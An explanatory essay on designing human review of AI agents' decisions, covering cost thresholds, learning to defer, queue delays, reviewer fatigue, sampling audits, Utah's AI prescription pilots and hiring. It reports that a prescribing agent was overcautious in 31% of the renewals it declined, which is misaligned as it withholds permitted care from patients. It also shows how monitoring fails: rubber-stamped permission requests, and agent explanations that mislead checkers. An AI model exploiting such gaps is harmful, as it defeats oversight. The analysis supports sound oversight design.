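Let *p* be the chance that a decision is wrong, *c* the reviewer's catch rate, *H* the harm that catching the error prevents, and *R* the cost of a review. On average, a review prevents harm worth *p* × *c* × *H*, so escalation pays when

p × c × H > R, or p > R / (c × H).

If an error does $500 of harm, a review costs $10 and the reviewer catches 70% of errors, the threshold is 10 / (0.7 × 500), or about 2.9%. The imaginary agent from earlier makes 1,000 decisions a day and gets 30 wrong, an error rate of 3%. If every decision were equally risky, the rule would require a person to review all 1,000, for an average net gain of 50 cents per review.

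This calculation ignores wrong overrides. Suppose the reviewer also objects to a share *f* of correct decisions, and each wrong override does harm *W*. Escalation then pays only when

p × c × H > R + (1 − p) × f × W.

If the reviewer has a false alarm rate of 5% and each wrong override does $100 of harm, the threshold rises to 4.2%. If a wrong override does as much harm as an error by the agent, the threshold rises to 9.3%, and sending all 1,000 decisions to this reviewer would do more harm than good.

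The catch rate isn't fixed either, because reviewers tend to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. At a catch rate of 30%, even the simple rule gives a threshold of 6.7%. The choice of *H* matters just as much. A lender that wrongly refuses a good applicant loses some interest, but the applicant may lose a house. If the lender counts only its own loss in *H*, it will escalate too few refusals.

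The rule also assumes a review is always available for $10. But once the reviewers have no spare time, checking one case means leaving another unchecked. The organisation should then rank cases by how much harm a review would prevent on average, and review the highest-ranked first.

### From rejecting a case to choosing who decides

The idea of letting a machine leave a case undecided goes back to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition, which he developed in a 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections. Under Chow's rule, the machine rejects a case when the expected loss from deciding it is at least as large as a fixed penalty for rejecting it. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states this rule as a theorem.

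Suppose that in a yes-or-no decision every error costs 1 and a rejection costs *c*. The machine answers yes if the probability of yes is above 1 − *c*, answers no if it is below *c*, and otherwise rejects the case. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of *c* = 0.2, where the machine decides alone only above 80% or below 20%. If a review costs $10 and an error does $500 of harm, *c* is 0.02, so the agent would decide alone only above 98% or below 2%. This rule matches the earlier cost rule when the reviewer catches every error and never raises a false alarm.

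Chow's rule takes no account of who receives the rejected case. Learning to defer, which *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits to Madras and colleagues, adds the reviewer's own errors to the calculation. In its basic form, which Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set out, the system defers when

P(reviewer is right about this case) ≥ P(agent is right about this case).

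Suppose an agent is 70% sure of its decision on each of two job applications. The reviewer is right about 95% of applications like the first, but only 60% of those like the second, which lists a diploma the reviewer doesn't know. Chow's rule treats the two alike because the agent is equally sure of both. Learning to defer sends the reviewer only the first. If there are several reviewers, it can send the second to one who knows the diploma.

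To learn such a policy, the system needs past cases with both the right answer and the reviewer's answer. Seeded errors and blind second reviews produce this data. The organisation also has to keep the data up to date, because a reviewer may be both more experienced and more tired than when it was collected. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), on routing among several experts, notes that its analysis doesn't cover experts whose behaviour changes or who aren't available.

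The basic rule also ignores the reviewer's time, so it would defer a case for the slightest gain in accuracy. A system can account for that time by adding a penalty for deferring. It is harder to account for how reviewers' behaviour changes with the cases they receive and what the AI tells them.

### An experiment on what to automate

Economists at MIT and Wharton took that behaviour into account in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026). They paid members of the public to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o, then a leading model. Participants could search the web, but the model had no internet access. The researchers calibrated the model's estimates so that about 80% of the statements it rated 80% likely to be true were true.

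In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing the AI's estimate of the chance that each was true. When the estimate was 50%, no better than a coin toss, people were right 62% of the time. When the AI was confident, people would have been right more often if they had copied it. The best policy was therefore to let the AI decide when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, and to have people decide the rest.

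The second stage tested that policy and several others on new participants, each of whom judged 40 statements:

| Who decided | Share of statements classified correctly |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

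Dividing the cases worked better than giving them all to people or all to the AI. It also cut the average human time per statement from about 45 seconds to 20. When people reviewed only the uncertain cases, showing them the AI's estimate made no significant difference, presumably because an estimate near 50% contains little information.

Participants put too much weight on their own judgement. Of the statements they declared definitely false, 29% were true. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI rated it 50% likely to be true. So a reviewer can put less work into a case and still disagree with a correct decision.

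People's share of the work shrinks as the AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, connected to the web. People would receive 13.9% of statements instead of 45.5%, and the accuracy they add over full automation would fall from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. In 1,000 decisions, that means 139 reviews for about four extra correct answers. At $10 a review and $500 an error, the reviews would cost $1,390 and prevent about $2,000 of harm. At $300 an error, they would prevent only about $1,200 of harm, which is less than they cost.

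The experiment is better evidence for the method than for any particular threshold. The participants were amateurs, and a credit officer may have information about an applicant that the AI lacks. The researchers also counted every mistake equally, so a lender that copied their thresholds would be treating a bad loan and a wrongful refusal as equally bad.

### Errors the agent is confident about

Suppose an organisation ranks the imaginary agent's 1,000 daily decisions by estimated risk and sends the top 80 to a reviewer. If those 80 contain 15 of the day's 30 errors, a reviewer who catches 70% of the errors they see will find about ten. The same reviewer would find fewer than two in 80 randomly chosen decisions. Ranking helps a great deal, but the reviewer never sees the other 15 errors.

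Sending more cases to a reviewer to find the remaining errors would cost more than it saved. The remaining 920 decisions have an error rate of about 1.6%, below the 2.9% threshold, so a $10 review would prevent less than $6 of harm on average.

These errors escape because whatever caused the mistake often makes the agent confident too. An agent that mistakes a foreign diploma for a lower qualification will report no doubt that the applicant doesn't qualify. Researchers have long known about the general problem. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that Chow's rule, which withholds a decision when the estimated probability of being correct is too low, performs poorly when the estimated probabilities are substantially wrong.

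Calibration doesn't solve this, because an estimate can be right on average and badly wrong for a small group. Suppose 20 of the 920 unreviewed decisions are about applicants with the troublesome diploma, and the agent gets ten of those wrong and five of the other 900. If it gives every decision a 1.6% risk of error, it is calibrated, yet it is wrong about half of the people with that diploma.

A fixed rule that escalates cases with the diploma would add 20 cases, or two hours of work, and a reviewer who catches 70% of errors would find seven of the ten. But somebody has to discover the fault before writing the rule. A second model may flag it, though a model with similar training could easily misread the diploma in the same way. Otherwise the organisation has to learn about the fault from appeals or from a random sample of past decisions.

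### How long cases wait

A reviewer who takes six minutes per case can clear ten an hour. If that reviewer receives ten an hour, the queue will never stabilize, because cases arrive irregularly and idle time in a quiet half hour can't be used on the rush that follows.

The simplest model of a queue gives the average time from a case's arrival to the reviewer's decision as

1 / (service rate − arrival rate).

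At eight arrivals an hour, the average wait is 1 / (10 − 8) hours, or 30 minutes. At 9.5 arrivals an hour, it is two hours, so increasing the workload by less than a fifth makes the wait four times as long. At ten or more, there is no stable average, and the backlog tends to grow as long as cases keep arriving at that rate.

The formula assumes that one reviewer takes cases in order of arrival, that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, that review times follow an exponential distribution (they vary widely around their average), and that nobody gives up waiting. It also assumes the queue has been running for a long time, so if the reviewer starts each morning with an empty queue, the average at 9.5 arrivals an hour will be lower than the formula gives. If every review took exactly six minutes, the averages would fall to 18 minutes and 63 minutes. The averages would rise if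 the agent sent its cases in bursts, as it might after processing many applications at once.

Averages also don't show how often cases would miss their deadline. In the same model, about 14% of cases take more than an hour when eight arrive per hour, and about 61% do when 9.5 arrive. With a one-hour timeout, the default would decide a large share of the busier reviewer's cases, even though the organisation had thought them important enough to escalate. AWS recommends monitoring queue length for this reason. An organisation should also track the share of escalated cases that time out.

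Routing cases by expertise makes waits longer. When two reviewers share one queue of 16 cases an hour, each case takes about 17 minutes on average, including the wait. When two specialists have separate queues of eight an hour, the average is 30 minutes. An organisation can reserve specialists for the cases that need them and send the rest to whoever is free.

With held review, one reviewer can handle the 80 cases a day from the running example, because the cases are already waiting in a pile. With synchronous review, where an applicant is waiting on the phone, the same reviewer can handle perhaps 64 cases in eight hours, and even then the average applicant waits half an hour. An organisation that promises an answer in minutes needs enough reviewers that they are idle for much of the day.

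### What happens to attention as approvals pile up

The queue formula also assumes that the reviewer works as well on the eightieth case as on the first. Measurements of coding agents give reason to doubt this. Claude Code originally asked users to approve commands and file changes one by one, and they approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't prove that users were careless, because most commands are harmless. But they rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them before starting work, which suggests they read plans more carefully than repeated requests to run commands.

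Anthropic then tested directly whether people pay attention to permission requests. A research firm gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic's automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

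The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, not from following anyone through a session. Anthropic also published the results to support its decision to make the checker the default. Still, testers missed 83% of dangerous commands before they had seen many requests, so tiredness can explain only part of the problem, and limiting the number of requests wouldn't have made them good reviewers.

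People also change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (stretches of work between messages from the user) compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

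That interpretation is plausible, but the number of interruptions doesn't measure how many errors people caught. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing context or corrections (32%), and another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Watching also works only if the reviewer can stop the agent partway through, which is possible during a long coding task but not when the agent sends a rejection email.

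Tired reviewers sometimes raise more false alarms instead of approving more. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who wrongly flagged 17.3% of healthy cases in the early morning and 28.3% in the late morning. A similar change in people reviewing an agent's decisions would mean more wrong overrides.

Mou and colleagues propose a system that tracks a reviewer's recent record and sends the reviewer fewer cases when that record worsens. It outperformed ordinary learning to defer in tests, though the experts were simulated. To use it, an organisation would have to find out quickly whether recent reviews were right. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, so it would probably have to test reviewers with deliberately planted errors.

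### When escalating more catches less

If attention declines with use, each unnecessary escalation makes the reviewer worse at the necessary ones. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled this effect. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first *C* cases. After that, each additional case lowers the catch rate by two percentage points until it reaches 20%:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

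where ℓ is the number of cases reviewed so far. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer reaches the minimum at the 65th case.

Turan applied the model to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, 83 of which needed approval or blocking. An automated guard scored each action's risk, and Turan varied the score at which the guard escalated an action to the reviewer. Dangerous actions got through when the guard didn't escalate them or the tired reviewer approved them.

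| Cases before the reviewer tires | Best share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan states that these results come from a simulation with no human reviewers. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes at first, unlike Anthropic's testers, and does not recover during breaks. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) also makes accuracy depend on the number of cases a person has received and leaves out short-term recovery. About two-thirds of the actions in Turan's simulation were dangerous, compared with 3% of the imaginary agent's decisions, so 64% is not a suitable target.

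The same thing can happen with less extreme numbers. Suppose a reviewer checks the 80 riskiest decisions each day and catches 70% of the errors in the first 40 and 30% in the last 40. If the 15 errors are spread evenly through the day, the reviewer catches 7.5 on average. If the organisation sends only the riskiest 40, and those contain 11 of the errors, the reviewer catches an average of 7.7 in half the time.

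With held review, a better option is to sort the day's cases and start with the riskiest 40. The reviewer then catches 7.7 errors in those and 1.2 in the rest, or 8.9 in total. A reviewer whose cases arrive live, with somebody waiting, has less freedom to choose the order.

### Whether to show the agent's answer first

Reviewers who see the agent's decision first may be drawn towards it, an effect called anchoring. An obvious remedy is to have them study the documents and record their own decision before they see the agent's. This also gives the organisation an independent opinion to compare with the agent's later.

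The fact-checking experiment offers some support. Participants who judged every statement without the AI's estimate spent about four seconds longer on each one than those who saw it. For statements that the AI rated very likely to be false, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that seeing that rating made people's own information less accurate by 2.7 percentage points. When people received only the uncertain cases, which are the ones an uncertainty trigger sends to a reviewer, hiding the AI's estimate had almost no downside.

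However, hiding the estimate lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points when people had to decide every case. Recording a view first may not prevent errors either, since participants in the teaching-video study did so and still missed more than half of the planted errors. Reviewers who trust their own judgement too much might also find it harder to abandon an opinion they have written down. In the fact-checking experiment, correcting participants' overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their neglect of the AI would have added only 0.1. Professionals may differ, because an earlier study found that radiologists neglected the AI's advice but weren't overconfident.

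Agarwal and colleagues conclude that combining people's own assessments with the AI's would add almost nothing to the best policy, raising accuracy from 74.9% to 75.3%. But they based this estimate on assessments that people gave after seeing the AI's assessment. None of their policies had people commit to a view before seeing the AI's assessment and then reconsider, so the experiment doesn't settle whether that sequence works.

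Showing reviewers the agent's reasons raises a similar problem. AWS wants reviewers to see them, to save time. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations before its automated checker looks at an action, so that they can't lead the checker to a bad decision. In its tests, a version of the checker that saw the explanations and the results of the agent's actions was worse at spotting overreach. The tests involved a model, not people, but a persuasive explanation could also mislead a hurried loan officer. The reviewer could read the documents first and the explanation afterwards.

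Every extra step takes time, however. If recording an independent view adds two minutes to a six-minute review, the reviewer clears 7.5 cases an hour instead of ten. If eight cases arrive each hour, the average wait is 30 minutes without the extra step, but the queue grows without limit once it is added. An organisation with that workload would have to hire another reviewer or ask for an independent view only where a wrong decision would do the most harm.

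## Reviewing decisions in batches after the fact

Once decisions have taken effect, nobody is waiting for the review, so the reviewer can spend longer on each file and compare many files. Mortgage lenders, for example, recheck samples of loans they have already made.

### Faults that show only across many cases

Suppose a hiring agent screens 200 applicants from each of two groups. Some applicants are clearly strong, some clearly lack a requirement, and others are borderline, such as a person with slightly too little experience but an excellent reference. A reasonable recruiter could accept or reject a borderline applicant.

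| Applicants | First group invited | Second group invited |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly strong | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Borderline | 30 of 60 | 10 of 60 |
| Clearly unqualified | 0 of 110 | 0 of 110 |
| All | 60 of 200 (30%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |

A reviewer who opens any of the 50 borderline rejections in the second group will find a defensible reason for the rejection and approve it. The reviewer has to compare the groups to see that the agent invited half of the borderline applicants in the first group to interview and a sixth of those in the second. If it had invited half in both, 20 more people in the second group would have had an interview.

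The overall rates of 30% and 20% wouldn't prove this without the breakdown, because even-handed decisions could have produced the same gap if the second group had contained fewer strong applicants. Chance can also produce a gap. If everyone had the same 25% chance of an invitation, the rates for two groups of 200 would differ by ten points or more only about 2% of the time, but the rates for two groups of 50 would do so nearly 30% of the time. A small employer may need to combine several months of decisions before it can learn anything from the comparison.

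Batches can also reveal drift, a gradual change in how the agent performs, which may happen because the supplier updates the model or a new kind of applicant applies. Suppose the imaginary agent's error rate doubles from 3% to 6%. A perfect reviewer who checks 80 random decisions a day would then find about five errors a day instead of two or three. One day's count would be weak evidence of the change, because even at the old rate the reviewer would find five or more errors on about one day in ten. Over five days, the reviewer would find about 24 errors instead of 12, which would almost never happen by chance at the old rate. Reviewers' standards can drift too, so the organisation should occasionally give them old files whose correct answers it has already settled.

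A third kind of fault comes from a single bad instruction. Suppose a lender tells its agent to refuse anyone who can't supply three recent payslips, forgetting that self-employed people don't have any. The agent gives a true reason for every refusal, so a reviewer who sees only one may let it pass. A reviewer who sorts the week's refusals by reason will see dozens of self-employed applicants in a row. Human loan officers might have made the same mistake, but some would probably have asked what the rule meant. Reid and colleagues note that language models are sensitive to small changes in wording, so even a harmless-looking edit to an agent's instructions can cause such a fault.

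### How many files to read

If a fault affects a share *q* of decisions and the reviewer catches a share *c* of the affected ones, the chance of finding no case in *n* random files is (1 − qc)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the reviewer needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − qc).

For a fault that affects 1% of decisions, this gives:

| Reviewer's catch rate for the fault | Files needed | Hours at six minutes a file |
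|---|---|---|
| 100% | 299 | 30 |
| 70% | 427 | 43 |
| 35% | 855 | 86 |

For rare faults, the number of files to review is close to 3/(qc), so halving the catch rate doubles it. A specialist who catches 70% of faults is therefore worth paying up to twice as much per file as a novice who catches 35%. If the specialist costs $20 a file and the novice $10, the review costs about $8,550 with either.

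An organisation that has only novices should spread them over different files. If two novices each read the same 427 files and their misses are independent, they have about a 92% chance of finding the fault. If they split 855 files between them, they have a 95% chance with almost the same work.

But reading more files can't make up for missing knowledge. The catch rate in the formula, *c*, is the rate for this particular fault, which may be far from the reviewer's average. A reviewer who has never heard of a certain foreign diploma may catch none of the cases where the agent misread it. In that case *c* is zero, and so is the chance of finding the fault.

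One wrong decision also looks like an isolated mistake. Three cases of the same fault might suggest a pattern, but to have a 95% chance of catching at least three, a perfect reviewer needs to review about 630 files, and one who catches 70% of cases needs to review about 900.

If a reviewer who never misses a particular fault finds no instance of it in 299 files, the organisation can be 95% confident that the fault affects less than 1% of decisions. If the reviewer catches only 70% of instances, the organisation can be 95% confident only that the fault affects less than about 1.4%.

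### Random, stratified and risk-based samples

These calculations apply only to random samples, in which every decision has the same chance of being selected. An organisation can instead take a set number of files from each group of interest (a stratified sample) or pick the files most likely to contain errors.

| Sample | What it can estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Random** | The overall error rate | Contains few cases from small groups |
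| **Stratified** | The error rate in each chosen group, and the overall rate after weighting | Somebody has to think of the groups first |
| **Risk-based** | The error rate among the selected files only | Misses errors that nobody expected |

Suppose the imaginary agent makes 7,000 decisions a week. Of these, 140 involve the foreign diploma, and the agent gets half of those wrong and 2% of the rest. A random sample of 400 decisions will contain about eight diploma cases, too few to measure their error rate well. A stratified sample of 100 diploma cases and 300 others would contain about 50 errors among the diploma cases and six among the others.

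Those 56 errors make up 14% of the sample, which overstates the agent's overall error rate because diploma cases are 25% of the sample but only 2% of all decisions. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of all decisions gives an overall rate of 0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 2%, or about 3%.

A risk-based sample finds more errors per file than a random one. The imaginary agent's 80 riskiest decisions contained 15 of the day's 30 errors, so about 19% of that sample was wrong. But reviewers couldn't have used the sample to work out that the error rate among the other 920 decisions was 1.6%. After the fact, an organisation has better clues about risk than it had at the time, such as complaints, missed loan payments or a pharmacist's query. It could spend most of its reviewers' time on files with such clues and still have them check 20 random files a day, which would add up to a random sample of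 400 over 20 working days.

Even a random sample gives the wrong error rate if nobody allows for the reviewer's mistakes. In 400 files with 12 errors, a reviewer with a 70% catch rate and a 5% false alarm rate will catch about eight errors and object to about 19 correct decisions. The reviewer will therefore call 7% of the files wrong, when the true figure is 3%. If *s* is the share the reviewer objects to, *f* the false alarm rate and *c* the catch rate, the corrected estimate is

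(s − f) / (c − f).

Here that is (0.07 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05), or about 3%. The correction needs good estimates of both rates, which the organisation can get by testing the reviewer with known errors. The correction doesn't show which objections are right, so a second person should check them before anyone changes the agent. Even with a perfect reviewer, 12 errors in 400 files could come from a true error rate of about 1.7% to 5.2%.

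### What a week's delay costs

At 1,000 decisions a day, a fault that affects 1% of them harms ten people a day. With weekly review, it can harm up to 70 people before anyone looks. If the reviewer misses the fault, it will harm another 70 before the next review.

The table shows how many people such a fault would affect, on average, before a reviewer first caught a case. The figures are for a fault that begins just after a review and a reviewer who reads 560 random files a week, either 80 at the end of each day or all 560 at the end of the week.

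| Reviewer's catch rate for the fault | Daily review | Weekly review |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 23 people | 71 people |
| 35% | 41 people | 81 people |

In this example, a novice who reads files daily limits the damage more than a specialist who reads them weekly, but only if the novice can recognise the fault and somebody acts on the first case found. An organisation could have novices read files daily and pass anything odd to a specialist, who would also check all the week's files for patterns.

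Delay matters less when the organisation can undo the harm, for example by refunding a wrongly charged fee, correcting a record or reopening an application. It matters more when a later correction can't undo the harm, such as when a patient has spent weeks on the wrong drug or a user has already heard bad advice from a therapy chatbot.

Many harms can be undone only for a limited time. A lender can reverse a wrongful mortgage refusal, but the applicant still loses the house if the seller has already accepted another offer. An organisation should therefore schedule its reviews before such deadlines. An employer that holds interviews on Fridays, for example, should review rejections by Thursday so that it can still interview anyone wrongly rejected.

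Wrong approvals can also be hard to undo. A borrower who should have been refused may already have spent the money, and demanding it back at once could do more harm than the original mistake.

### Three months of reading chat logs

Batch review also depends on people reading files attentively for months. Faas and colleagues studied eight statistics tutors who did this kind of work alongside teaching and grading. The tutors looked for undesirable behaviour in students' chats with the AI learning assistant and wrote feedback on at least five conversations a week. A researcher sat in on their weekly meetings, and the tutors filled in four questionnaires and discussed the work in two workshops, after six and twelve weeks.

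At the first workshop, the tutors described reviewing as tiring, boring and tedious. One complained that it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students. They enjoyed it more when they expected their feedback to make a difference, and one called correcting the assistant "a dopamine hit". Some also valued learning things they could use in their own teaching.

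The tutors mainly complained that they couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything. For the first two months it didn't, because the lecturer wanted to check its quality before letting it affect students. The tutors were also unsure what to look for. One noticed having objected to something in one chat and to its opposite in another. An organisation that reviews decisions in batches can't count errors reliably unless its reviewers agree on what an error is.

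In week nine, the researchers changed the interface so that tutors could filter conversations by features such as length, save them for later, share them with one another and receive comments on their own feedback. Tutors could also message a student without learning who it was, which let them correct misunderstandings directly for the first time. At the same time, the researchers used the tutors' feedback to rewrite the assistant's instructions, mainly telling it to keep explanations short and give away less in its hints.

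Seven of the eight tutors liked being able to choose conversations, and several valued sharing them, which they had already been doing through private channels. In the questionnaires, the sense of mastery rose for all but one tutor. But the tutors still found the work repetitive and doubted that their feedback mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that better software can't solve this if reviewers never see what their corrections do.

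The study had no comparison group, and the tutors' own coursework got heavier towards the end, which may have affected their later ratings. It also didn't measure how many faults the tutors caught, so it is better evidence of what discourages reviewers than of how well they review.

The most popular change, letting reviewers choose which conversations to review, means the sample is no longer random. If tutors pick the longest or oddest conversations, nobody can use their findings to estimate how often the assistant goes wrong. An organisation could assign each reviewer some conversations at random and let them choose the rest. Two tutors suggested grouping similar conversations so that they could comment on them all at once, which would reduce repetition and make recurring faults easier to notice.

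### Starting with full review and moving to samples

An organisation that doesn't yet know how good its agent is can review every decision before it takes effect, then review only samples once it has enough evidence. Utah has taken this approach with AI prescription renewals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out three phases:

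| Phase | Patients | Physicians' review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

News reports described the first phase differently. Fortune (2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, and Axios reported a similar rule for each drug class. The agreement counts patients and doesn't mention a separate quota for each class. Its drug list covers at least nine classes, including heart, diabetes and psychiatric drugs. If 2% of the first 250 patients ask for drugs in one class, physicians will see only five such cases before the agent starts renewing those drugs without prior review. A quota of 250 for each of nine classes would require 2,250 reviews but would test the agent on every class.

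The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the agent, but sets no pass marks. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a reply to medical licensing board members who wanted the pilot suspended, states that the agent must show consistent safety in each phase before the next begins. It adds that reviewers score every disagreement for risk, and that the state can change or cancel the pilot. Without pass marks, officials can treat one dangerous disagreement as more serious than ten trivial ones, but outsiders can't check whether the agent has passed.

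The state's agreement with Legion does set pass marks: more than 98% agreement in the first 250 cases and more than 99% in the next 1,000. The two tests differ greatly in strength:

| True rate of disagreement | Chance of passing the first test | Chance of passing the second test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 46% |
| 3% | 13% | Almost zero |

An agent with a 3% disagreement rate has about a one-in-eight chance of passing the first test. It would almost certainly fail the second, but by then its renewals would already have gone to patients. A tenth disagreement in the second test would make passing impossible and would come after about 333 cases on average, so the state should stop the test there instead of waiting for all 1,000. After both tests, Legion moves to ongoing sampling and checks prompted by incidents, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions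 in New Pilot*.

Doctronic's early results show how much the agreement rate depends on how agreement is counted. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the first physician didn't accept 9% of renewal recommendations and wanted more information in those cases, such as laboratory results. A second physician then reviewed them, and Fierce Healthcare reported that at least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of all cases, compared with 91% for the first physician alone. But the second physician didn't recheck renewals that the first had approved, so the second review could only raise the figure.

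When the agent declined to renew a prescription and passed the case to a physician, the physician agreed in 69% of cases and thought the agent too cautious in the other 31%. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the licensing board, reports that physicians agreed with the agent about as often as with each other and that most disagreements involved only mild risk. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. These results are encouraging, but they come from a phase in which a physician could stop any bad renewal, so they don't show how patients would fare without that check.

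Doctronic was still in the first phase after seven months. Fierce Healthcare described the second phase as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires physicians to review every case. If ten of the 1,000 renewals had the same fault, perfect reviewers would find all ten by reading everything, but would have only about a 65% chance of finding even one in a sample of 100. In the third phase, if there were 1,000 renewals a month and ten had the fault, a 5% sample would have about a 40% chance of including at least one of them. The chance of finding a fault depends on the number of files reviewed, so a service with few patients needs to review a larger percentage of them.

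The evidence from full review also becomes less useful if the agent changes. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals, since physicians had found it too cautious. That could help patients, but it could also let through renewals that the earlier version would have passed to a physician. TechTarget quotes the health policy scholar Michelle Mello's warning about "scope creep", in which suppliers make major changes to an accepted system with less scrutiny than it first received. The agreement doesn't require a return to full review after such a change. Physicians should at least review in advance the kinds of renewal that only the new version approves. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists four companies with pilots in the state by October, which makes the question more pressing.

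### What has to follow a finding

When a reviewer finds a fault, the organisation should first stop it from affecting more people, for instance by holding similar decisions for review. Then it has to find out how many people the fault has already affected. Suppose a reviewer who makes no mistakes finds the fault in three of 299 files drawn at random from a week's 7,000. The best estimate is that about 70 people were affected, though the number could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to 200, and the sample identifies only three of them.

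If the affected files have something in common, the organisation can search for it and review every match. Reviewing all 140 of the week's diploma cases would take 14 hours. The organisation should then check earlier weeks until it finds when the fault began. If the files have nothing in common that it can search for, it can run a corrected version of the agent on old cases and have people review those where the answer changes. Some answers may change for reasons unrelated to the fault. Both versions may also make the same mistake, so reviewers should read a random sample of the cases where the answer stayed the same as well.

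The organisation then has to correct the past cases, including those of people who never complained. When the problem is unequal rates between groups, it may be impossible to tell who was treated wrongly. In the hiring example, about 20 of the 50 borderline applicants in the second group missed an interview they would otherwise have had, but no file shows which 20. The fairest remedy is probably to have someone reconsider all 50 without knowing their group, using the standard that the agent applied to the first group.

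Changing the agent may mean rewriting an instruction, giving it a missing document or taking a task away from it. Utah removed one drug from Doctronic's list during the pilot, according to the State of Utah's presentation. Before releasing a new version, the organisation should test it on old cases the agent got right as well as those it got wrong, because a new instruction can fix one fault and cause another.

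After the change, reviewers need a larger sample than usual of the affected kind of case. If they read 59 randomly chosen new diploma cases and all are correct, the organisation can be 95% confident that the agent now gets fewer than 5% of diploma cases wrong, provided that the reviewers would have recognised every error. At 20 diploma cases a day, collecting the sample takes at least three days, and until the review is finished the organisation can hold each diploma decision for a person to release.

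## Human review in hiring

Employers that recruit with AI agents usually leave the final choice to a person. By then most applicants have been eliminated, and often nobody has looked at their applications.

### Where a person looks

Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 US recruiters who use generative AI, mostly tools that write or summarise text. Such tools can work at every stage of recruitment, and if they do, a person typically sees only part of each stage:

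| Stage | What an agent may do | What a person usually sees | What usually goes unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job design | Draft the criteria, interview questions and scoring guide | The drafts | The people the criteria will exclude |
| Sourcing | Search a CV database and recommend people to contact | The top of the list | Everyone further down |
| CV screening | Score, rank or reject applications | The applications that pass | The rejections |
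| Interview | Ask questions, transcribe the answers and rate them | A summary and a score | Most recordings, and applicants who didn't finish |
| Ranking and offer | Put the finalists in order | The finalists | Everyone who left earlier |

The recruiters felt in control. One said she didn't necessarily have to double-check whom her screening tool filtered out. Another uses an agent that approves 15% of applicants, and she moves those applicants to the next stage "almost blindly", but she still feels in control because she is responsible for the result. A third adds AI summaries of interviews to applicants' files for the hiring manager, and said people very rarely go back to the transcript.

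Surati and colleagues call AI an "invisible architect" of hiring decisions, because it also drafts the criteria that recruiters later apply. A reviewer who checks a rejection against criteria the agent wrote can tell whether the agent followed them, but not whether they suit the job.

The interviews don't establish how common these habits are. The researchers contacted 560 people to find most of their 22 participants, who described their own work from memory. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. That figure doesn't measure how closely people reviewed the applications.

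### The rejections nobody reads

An employer will probably notice at the interview if the agent has passed a weak applicant. But the employer gets no feedback when the agent rejects a strong one, because they never meet, and the applicant can't tell whether the rejection was a mistake.

Suppose an agent screens 2,000 applications for 20 jobs, invites 200 people to an interview and rejects the other 1,800. Of the applicants, 240 deserve an interview, but the agent invites only 180 of them and rejects the other 60, a quarter of the good applicants. The recruiter meets only the 200 invited applicants, finds that 90% are good and concludes that the agent works well.

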